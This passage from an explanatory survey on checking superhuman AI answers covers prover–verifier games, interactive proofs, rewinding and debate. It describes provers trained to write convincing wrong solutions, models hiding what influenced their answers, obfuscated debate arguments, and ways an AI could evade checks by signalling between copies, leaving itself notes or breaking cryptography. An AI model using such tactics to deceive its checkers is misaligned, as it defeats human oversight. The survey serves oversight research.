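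Barstad gave only toy examples and meant the method for future AIs. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes the closest experiment, a 2020 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw just one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The method would probably work better with steps of pure logic than with steps in ordinary prose.

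### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

In a prover–verifier game, a strong model (the prover) learns to write solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school math problems.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first rewarded the prover, the model that writes solutions, only for correct answers. It got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimized ones.

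Kirchner and colleagues then trained the prover against a verifier built with about a thousandth of its computing power. In the first phase of each round, the verifier practiced telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. In the second, the prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role was "helpful" and incorrect ones when its role was "sneaky". The next round's verifier trained on the sneaky solutions, so the prover had to find new ways to fool it.

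In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution was correct until the last line, where it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. Its only mistake was using the wrong number from the question, which is easier to miss than an arithmetic error.

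By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover's accuracy had improved about half as much as it did when training rewarded only correct answers. This shortfall is an example of a "legibility tax", the loss in performance from making a model's work easy to check.

The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds up, the method produces a model that can write clear, correct solutions and, when instructed differently, convincing wrong ones.

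The verifier's size also mattered. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and it produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as big as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but hard for people to check. Poor training settings might explain both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues suspected that a verifier can be too weak to verify solutions. If so, people might be too weak to check a superintelligence's answers, however it writes them.

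The experiment also relied on problems whose answers were already known. Nobody could reward the prover for being right on questions that only a superintelligence can answer, so developers would have to hope that a prover trained on known problems would still write checkable solutions to these.

### Later versions of the game

Several groups have since changed the design. In *Self-Proving Models* (2025), Noga Amit and colleagues replaced the trained verifier with a fixed, handwritten procedure and trained a model to convince it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the procedure has to resist every possible prover, and that only the model's success in proving true answers is an average over many questions. This guarantee is much stronger than a trained verifier can give, but it is available only for tasks where someone can write such a procedure.

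Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution so that a weaker verifier can check it, keeping the same answer. The solver got 57.0 percent of its test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9 percent. A model they trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3 percent, but they note that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the gap. The result suggests that making solutions checkable need not reduce accuracy, but the models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

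Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used no training. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer graduate-level science questions and break the case for each answer into three to five claims that a checker could test separately. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then accepted the answer, rejected it, or challenged the most suspicious claim. Haiku accepted 77 percent of the answers without Sonnet changing them, and 84.2 percent of those were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version accepted only 43 percent of answers, but 97.6 percent of those were right.

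The verifier knew the subject of those questions fairly well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of harder questions from many academic fields, the answers accepted in some of the weaker pairs were right no more often than the rejected ones, or even less often. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to challenge the prover. Such a verifier still reads a handful of short claims and gives a verdict, but the verdict doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

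Sonnet was trying to give correct answers, but in two further tests Zhang and colleagues told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defenses. A superintelligence would presumably be better at defending wrong answers.

There is also some evidence that more capable models explain themselves less well to weaker ones. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models. For the problems that all 12 had answered correctly, it gave two much weaker models increasingly long portions of the reasoning and recorded how often the weak models reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last in how much its reasoning helped. The overall trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how much its reasoning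 helped, and there were exceptions such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the three most accurate models and whose reasoning helped the most.

In the same study, shorter reasoning was less helpful to weak models. Gemma-3-12B used 686 tokens on average and ranked seventh for helping them, while OpenReasoning-32B used 5,716 and ranked second, even though its reasoning was repetitive. A strong model can shorten its reasoning by skipping steps that are easy for it but that a weaker reader may need.

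### What shortness buys

A person can read every step of a one-page justification, recheck the doubtful ones and show the page to colleagues. An error is easier to find there than in 17 million lines. The reader also doesn't have to trust a summary, an auditor or a prediction of what other reviewers would think.

But a short argument can easily be wrong. A well-known example starts from two equal numbers, a and b, neither of them zero:

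1. a = b
2. a² = ab
3. a² − b² = ab − b²
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)
5. a + b = b
6. 2b = b, so 2 = 1

Step 5 cancels a − b from both sides, which breaks the rule against dividing by zero. Lean would reject the step immediately, and so would most people who remember the rule. Someone who never learned it could read all six lines repeatedly and find nothing wrong.

Experts can be in the same position. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that four colors are enough for any map in which neighboring countries must have different colors. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a case that the proof didn't cover. The theorem itself turned out to be true.

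AI explanations can mislead people in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations helped people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. An AI that can draft many justifications and submit the most persuasive one would make this problem worse.

Limiting the length of a justification reduces the work of checking it, but doesn't by itself lower the false-acceptance rate, which depends on whether the reader can recognize a bad step. A tight limit could even raise that rate if the AI meets the limit by packing more into each step than the reader can judge.

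### True answers that have no short justification

If people accept only answers with short justifications, they will have to reject some true ones. A result from 2016 is an extreme example. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The question was whether every positive whole number could be colored red or blue so that no triple is all one color.

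The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be colored red or blue so that no three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c² all have the same color. The justification is a list of 7,824 colors, which would fill a few pages, and a computer can check every triple against it in an instant. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that no such coloring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. They had to rule out all 2^7,825 colorings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Their program eliminated huge groups of colorings at a time and took two days on 800 processors. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and one person would need about 250,000 years to read that much ordinary text.

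A program has checked this proof, but the proof would still fail any test that requires a person to follow it. Nobody has shown that a short proof is impossible, and someone may find one.

For some other statements, mathematicians do know that no short proof exists. The idea goes back to Kurt Gödel, who published a note on the length of proofs in 1936. Take any reliable system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and consider this statement:

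"This statement has no proof in this system with fewer than 10^100 symbols."

Suppose the statement had a proof with fewer than 10^100 symbols. Then the statement would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which a reliable system never does. So no such proof exists, and the statement is true. The system can prove it, because there are only finitely many texts with fewer than 10^100 symbols, and a proof could check each one and show that none of them proves the statement. But that proof, like every other proof of the statement in the system, has at least 10^100 symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

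The paragraph above is a short and convincing argument for the statement. It can be short because it assumes that the system is reliable, which the system cannot prove about itself. Gödel made the general point in his note that moving to a stronger system makes some proofs enormously shorter. Whether an answer has a short justification therefore depends partly on what the checker is already willing to assume. An AI could often shorten its argument by asking people to accept one more principle, but they would then have to decide whether that principle is true.

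There is also no formula that takes a theorem's length and gives a limit long enough for its shortest proof. If there were, a computer could decide whether any statement is a theorem by generating every text up to that limit and checking whether one of them is a proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for every statement. As a result, for some theorems that take only a line to state, even the shortest proof is extremely long.

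Running more copies of an AI might turn up a short proof that people had missed, but it can't make the shortest possible proof any shorter.

Gödel's statement is artificial, and his result doesn't show that useful answers are often like it. The coloring problem is more worrying because it resembles questions people would want to ask. "No coloring works" and "this microbe never does any harm" are both claims about every one of a vast number of cases. Such claims sometimes have short proofs, when a single principle covers all the cases. Nobody knows how often claims about the safety of a drug or a power grid will have one.

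### Reasons for an answer and the way the AI reached it

The bacon document and the full list of rejected designs also differ in subject, since the document gives reasons to believe the answer and the list records how the oracle arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues call the first legibility and the second explainability, and point out that a model's output can have either without the other. Zhang and colleagues likewise ask when people can verify a claim without access to the process that produced it.

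In mathematics, it is harmless for a justification to differ from how the AI reached its answer. An AI might guess that a theorem is true because it resembles others in its training data, and then construct an unrelated proof. If the proof is valid, the theorem is true.

Advice is different, because the reasons for it are rarely conclusive. Suppose a patient asks an AI to choose between surgery and medication, and it recommends surgery for three reasons, all of them true. There may be stronger reasons for medication. The patient is relying on the AI to have weighed the reasons on both sides and mentioned the ones that mattered. If the AI recommended surgery because the patient seemed to want it, the patient could confirm all three reasons and still have no good grounds for choosing surgery.

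Experiments show that language models leave out what influenced their answers when they explain them. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason at length before they answer. They added hints to the questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning disclosed the use of the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

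Newer models have replaced both of these, and the rates may have changed. Outsiders have trouble finding out, because companies no longer show the full reasoning of their best models. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their study because developers who use these models receive only summaries of the reasoning.

Training a model to reason more legibly may not solve this. Kirchner and colleagues warn that putting pressure on the reasoning itself could teach a model to hide its intentions, so they suggested a separate translator, like the one Kim and Lee later built. The translator leaves the solver's reasoning alone, so people can still inspect it for signs of trouble. But Kim and Lee count a translation as "faithful" if it ends with the same answer, even if every step is different. That is good enough for school math. For medical advice, such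 a translator would write the most convincing case it could for a recommendation, whatever had led to it. The patient would be better off with evidence that doesn't depend on the AI's honesty, such as the results of a trial comparing the recommended treatment with an alternative.

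## Can a justification too long to read still be checked?

A program had to go through all 200 terabytes of the coloring proof to check it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have found ways to test a long calculation or proof with far less work. The checker asks a few random questions about the calculation or proof and almost always catches a wrong result. Several of these methods work even if the *prover* (whoever supplies the answer) has unlimited computing power, so they work against any number of copies of an AI.

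### Testing a matrix product

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two matrices, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second. For A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], where the inner brackets are rows, the top left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The whole product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. Suppose a prover claims the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], which has one wrong entry.

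In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that catches such errors without multiplying the matrices. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, the two always agree. Here there are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
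| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The vector (1, 0) misses the error because it multiplies the second column of C by zero. Two of the four vectors expose it, so a random one catches it half the time.

If the product is wrong, at least half of the possible vectors will reveal it, however large the matrices are. Each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one number in r. Switching only that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. The chance that twenty independent trials all miss a wrong product is therefore at most about one in a million.

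Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. One trial uses each of the three matrices' 300 million entries once, so 20 trials take about 6 billion steps, roughly 170 times fewer. If the checker picks each number in r from a million values instead of two, a single trial is about as reliable as those 20.

The checker must choose r after receiving C, so that the prover can't know r in advance. If the prover knew that the checker would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C, much as the sudoku solver could cheat a checker who read only rows. More thinking doesn't help the prover predict a fair coin, so a wrong product from a million copies is as likely to fail the check as one from a single copy.

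People make mistakes even in short calculations, and Zhang and colleagues allow for this in an example. A reviewer has a fixed amount of effort and can either multiply two matrices directly or run five Freivalds checks. With the reliability figures they assume, the risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2 percent for direct multiplication and 3.3 percent for the five checks. But they did not measure how well people do either task, and the two risks are about equal if direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assume.

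Random questions save work only if an error affects many of the possible questions. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks just one, a random check has a 1 in 100 chance of testing that requirement. A reviewer who carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time would need more than 300 random checks to bring the risk of accepting the faulty schedule down to 5 percent. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks. The more powerful methods rewrite a claim so that a single error shows up almost everywhere.

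### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak checker tests a claim by asking a powerful prover random questions. An honest prover can convince the checker of any true claim, but no prover has more than a small probability of convincing it of any false one. This second property is called *soundness*.

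The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues devised around 1990, is the basis of many interactive proofs. It can confirm how many combinations of true and false values make a logical formula true. For example, three of the eight possible combinations for x, y and z make the formula "(x or y) and z" true.

The protocol first turns the formula into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "and" becomes multiplication, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The result is g = (x + y − xy)z, which equals 1 for each combination that makes the formula true and 0 for the others. Summing g over all eight combinations gives 3. The protocol relies on the fact that g can also be evaluated at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as x = 5.

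1. The prover claims that the total is 3. It leaves x open, adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, and sends the result, x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for x and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. Since x + 1 is then 6, the prover must show that the four remaining combinations add up to 6. It leaves y open and sends 5 − 4y. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6.
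3. The checker picks y = 3, which makes 5 − 4y equal to −7. The prover sends −7z, and putting in 0 and 1 gives 0 − 7 = −7.
4. The checker picks z = 2, which gives −14. It then calculates g for x = 5, y = 3 and z = 2, gets −14 as well, and accepts.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 4. Sending x + 1 would fail the first check, so it must send something else, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The lines x + 1 and 2x + 1 cross only at x = 0. If the checker picks x = 5, the prover must now defend a total of 11 when the true total is 6. The prover can avoid being caught only if the checker picks a value where the false line crosses the true one. If the checker picks from a million values each time, the chance of this happening in at least one of the three rounds is at most three in a million.

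Trying all eight combinations is quicker than running the protocol. But 100 variables have about 10^30 combinations, and the protocol takes only 100 rounds to check their total. Longer formulas produce curves that can cross in several places, so the checker picks from a larger range of numbers. By the end, the checker has good evidence that the total is right but has learned almost nothing about why it is right.

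The guarantee is itself a theorem, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves it in Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean.

### IP = PSPACE

The sum-check protocol can also confirm that the total is zero, meaning that no combination makes the formula true. A "no" answer like this may have no short certificate, but a short exchange with a prover can replace one.

Adi Shamir extended the method to a much larger class of questions. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, gives the result as IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which a quick checker can confirm a "yes" through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

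One example is whether White can force a win at chess within 40 moves. A computer can search every line of play with little memory, because it needs to store only the line it is on. White's complete plan might cover 10^59 lines, but a checker could confirm that a winning plan exists without seeing it.

The honest prover may have far too much work to do. In the formula with 100 variables, it has to add up about 10^30 combinations. A million copies, each handling a million combinations a second, would need about 40 billion years. The coloring problem is equivalent to a formula with 7,825 variables. Heule and colleagues' program could rule out huge groups of colorings at once, but no one knows how to use such shortcuts when the variables can be numbers like 5. So IP = PSPACE shows that a weak checker is no obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can build the prover.

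A prover can sometimes produce a proof that can be checked for particular questions. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker that uses interactive proofs to certify its results. A model checker is a program that tests whether a hardware or software design can ever behave incorrectly.

### Delegated computation

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked in *Delegating Computation* (2017, first published in 2008) what a prover with realistic resources could prove. Earlier theorists often called the all-powerful prover Merlin, so the subtitle, "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", uses the Harry Potter word for people without magic.

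Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit with many layers, each using the results of the layer before it. The prover makes a claim about the final output. A version of the sum-check protocol reduces this to a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the input, which the checker already has. The honest prover's work grows as a fixed power of the size of the computation. The checker's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input, multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on the number of layers. The protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

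The number of layers is the time the computation would take if all the steps that could run at the same time did. A computation that divides well among many copies has few layers for its size, so it is among those that take the least work to check this way, contrary to what the argument from copies suggests.

Goldwasser and colleagues were thinking of volunteer computing, in which thousands of home computers share a search. A dishonest volunteer could report that a range contains no solution without having searched it. In the search for three cubes that add up to 42, such a false report could hide a smaller solution from someone who wants to know that none exists. In principle, each home computer could prove that it had searched its range, and a skeptic could check the proofs without repeating the search.

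The method confirms that a computer ran a given program correctly. A language model is a program, so a company could prove that a certain model produced a certain answer, but the answer might still be wrong. To check the answer itself, someone has to write a program or formula that defines a correct answer.

### Reading a proof in a few places

In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy wrote that a single reliable PC could monitor a herd of supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software. Their work led to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem of 1992. Under the theorem, anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a few randomly chosen symbols. The checker always accepts a valid proof, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false statement with, say, 99 percent probability. It reads the same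 number of symbols whether the proof is one page or 200 terabytes long.

The rewriting spreads each error widely. For example, the three bits 1, 0 and 1 can be rewritten as a table with one entry for each of the eight ways to select some, all or none of them. Each entry records whether the selected bits add up to an odd or an even number. Changing the first bit changes the four entries whose selections include it. Checking one entry at random therefore has a 50% chance of detecting a change to a single original bit.

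The checker also has to test that the table really encodes a proof and that the proof is valid, which it can do with a few more random look-ups. The table doubles in length with each extra bit of the proof, so it would be useless for a long one. The PCP theorem relies on shorter encodings, which use polynomials much as the sum-check protocol does. The first constructions were still far too big to build, but later relatives are practical enough for blockchains to use them.

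The prover must not be able to change the proof once the checker starts asking questions. If it makes up each symbol as the checker asks for it, it can choose whatever will pass. To prevent this, the prover usually first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole proof, so the checker can detect any later change. Computer scientists call the result an *argument* instead of a proof, because it is sound only against provers that cannot break the cryptography.

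A superintelligence might be able to break the cryptographic assumption. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny. If OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, there is a faster way to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and much of today's cryptography depends on that problem being hard. More copies could help by adding computing power to an attack.

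### Two provers in separate rooms

Detectives question two suspects separately so that neither can fit a story to the other's answers. A checker can do the same with two provers, without cryptography. It asks the first prover several questions about a long proof and asks the second only one of them. The second prover doesn't know the other questions, so it can't adapt its answer to them. If the first prover adapts its answers, it risks contradicting the second.

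Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed around 1990 that a weak checker can confirm a "yes" answer to any question in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate with each other. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificates can be exponentially long, so even a short question might have a certificate that no computer could store. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved it. It also contains the question of whether a player can force a win on an n-by-n chessboard with no limit on the number of moves.

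So running a second copy of an AI can make more answers checkable. Going from two copies to a million neither enlarges nor shrinks the set of checkable answers. The copies can agree on a strategy in advance, so being identical does no harm, but they must not communicate while the checker is questioning them. This may be hard to guarantee with a superintelligence, which might find ways to signal that nobody had thought to block.

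Guan and colleagues get a similar effect from one AI. The checker saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. The AI doesn't remember the earlier question, so its answer can't depend on that question. The method works because an AI is software, but it fails if the AI can leave itself a note in storage that the checker doesn't restore.

### Paying the prover to tell the truth

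In 2012 Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali proposed *rational proofs*, in which the checker pays the prover in such a way that the truth earns the most on average. Suppose the checker wants to know what fraction of combinations make the formula "(x or y) and z" true. The prover answers with a fraction p. The checker then tries one random combination, records a 1 if the formula is true and a 0 if it is false, and pays

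$1 − (result − p)²

The true fraction is 3/8. The prover earns 76.6 cents on average if it answers 3/8 and 75 cents if it answers 1/2, and every other false answer also earns less than the true one. This is a form of Brier's scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting their honest probabilities. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) uses the rule differently, to pay several provers at once.

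The checker does very little work, but unlike in an interactive proof, it has to assume that the prover wants as much money as possible and has no stronger motive. A prover that would gain more than a dollar from a false answer should lie, and the single random test would probably not expose it. The prover must also care about tiny amounts. With 100 variables, an answer that is off by one combination costs it an average of 1/2^200 dollars, which has 60 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

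### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and give a proof that a fixed procedure could check. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair 3 and −2, because 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 6. The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic and that 6 divides both numbers, so no false answer can pass.

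An ordinary model of this size gave the right answer 99.8 percent of the time, but without proof. A model trained on examples of accepted proofs was right 98.8 percent of the time but proved only 60.3 percent of its answers. Further training on the model's own proofs that the checker had accepted raised the share of proven answers to 78.3 percent. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation raised that share to 96 percent. A model can therefore be much better at finding answers than at proving them, and a user who accepts only proven answers will reject some correct ones.

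Amit and colleagues needed a separate model for each skill. Their idea of rewarding a model when a program accepts its output has since become common and is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But most such training compares the output with a known answer or runs a test. When a user later asks something new, the model answers without a proof. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the checker as well as the prover, so it loses the proven limit on the false-acceptance rate.

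### When the answer depends on human judgment

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider tasks that can't be fully formalized, such as writing a legal contract. They treat such a task as a computation that sometimes relies on a person's judgment, for instance about whether a passage is acceptable. The protocol behind IP = PSPACE doesn't work for these tasks because it has to turn every step into arithmetic, and nobody has a formula for that judgment.

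Chen and colleagues found interactive proofs for computations that are *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments change. If a computation can tolerate changes to 10 percent of its judgments and the prover claims a wrong result, more than 10 percent of the judgments in the prover's supporting record must be false. A person who answers 44 randomly chosen questions from that record will then find at least one false judgment 99 percent of the time, whether the record contains a thousand judgments or a billion. The prover uses an interactive proof to show that the rest of the computation is correct.

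Guan and colleagues built a faster version that uses rewinding. In place of a person, they used an image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and was right 59.4 percent of the time. A program took a majority vote over as many as 67 million of these guesses. To confirm the result of the largest vote, the checker consulted the classifier about 80 times. Its chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the vote alone would have taken. Guan and colleagues expect this overhead to be smaller when each judgment is slow, as a person's would be.

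Many of the answers people would want from a superintelligence are fragile, unlike a majority vote. A single clause can make "This contract has no ruinous clause" false. If there is one such clause among 1,000, then 44 random questions will find it about 4 percent of the time. Asking several people about each sampled clause would make each judgment more reliable, but it wouldn't make the sample more likely to include the bad clause. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation of this fragile kind. A second AI that pointed to the bad clause would solve the problem, which is the idea behind debate, but the checker would then have to assume that one of the two AIs is truthful.

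## Can copies of the AI check one another?

In a *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AIs whose work people can't judge unaided. The debaters can be two copies of one model. A debate goes as follows:

1. Both copies see the question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
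3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which copy said the most true and useful things.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount.

In Irving and colleagues' example, two debaters argue over where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, the debate follows a single line of argument, without covering matters like the beaches or the weather, and ends at a small point that the judge can settle.

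The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in a particular setting.

### Counting primes

One of their examples is counting prime numbers, and a small version shows how a debate narrows a disagreement. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but Alice says there are 19. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until only one number is left in the range.

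| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 49–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 49 is prime. The judge sees that 49 = 7 × 7 and declares Bob the winner. The judge did a few additions and tested one number, without needing the true counts. If the range went up to 2^100, the debate would take 100 splits instead of six. Had Alice given the right total, she could have answered truthfully at every split, and Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

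If both sides play perfectly, a quick judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. Every such question can be rewritten as a game with a limited number of turns, in which the first player has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is "yes". Suppose the question is whether White can force a win at chess within 40 moves. Alice plays White, Bob plays Black, and the judge only enforces the rules and checks whether White delivers checkmate in time. If Black has a defense, a perfect Bob will find it, so the judge needs to check only one game instead of the 10^59 lines in White's complete plan.

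Interactive proofs with a single prover cover the same questions as debate. But as Chen and colleagues explain, debate also works when some steps are human judgments.

The judge also has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made up of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one mistake. With a billion operations, the location takes 30 bits. The judge reads those, plus three more for the disputed result and its two inputs.

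These guarantees assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. To choose the right half each time, Bob must know how many primes it contains, and nobody knows a practical way to count the primes up to 2^1000.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions (*Debate update*). They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. One was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the remedy is similar to rewinding. The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which has no record of the rest of the debate.

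Researchers studying AI debate found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains an actual factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but if he could always tell which, he could find a factor and break a widely used type of encryption. He therefore has to guess which range to challenge, and if he guesses wrong, Alice is defending a true statement and wins.

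Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They were more worried by a general recipe that worked on all the physics questions they were studying. The dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that is about 50 percent likely to be true if the main answer is wrong, and argues that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, some of the sub-claims are false, though even the dishonest debater doesn't know which, and together the sub-claims can support almost anything.

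The judge then sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably sound and the other says probably has a flaw somewhere. An honest debater with a long argument can end up in the same position. The only difference is that every step the judge checks is right in the honest argument, while almost every step is right in the dishonest one.

More copies wouldn't solve this. If Bob had a million copies to search for the flaw, they could examine a million times as many steps. But splitting every claim in two doubles the number of steps, so Alice can cancel out Bob's copies with 20 more rounds of splitting.

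Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. The argument must be short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing everything out, or giving odds

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their version of debate, Alice has to write out her whole argument, down to steps that a person can judge. Bob can read all of it with about as much work as Alice did, so Alice can't hide a flaw from him. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the task is. For a legal contract, a person would see only a few sentences.

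The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, is that an argument that is short in the AI's own terms may be far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Alice would then have no way to defend a true answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets Bob express uncertainty instead. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim until a person judges the last one. If Alice named the right direction, her reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was.

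Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges, only one of which contains a factor. Bob gives each range a 10 percent chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by just 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten more, he is off by 1 point on each. An argument whose flaw Alice can't find therefore gains her almost nothing. The proof shows that Bob can choose probabilities that Alice can't exploit on average, with effort comparable to hers.

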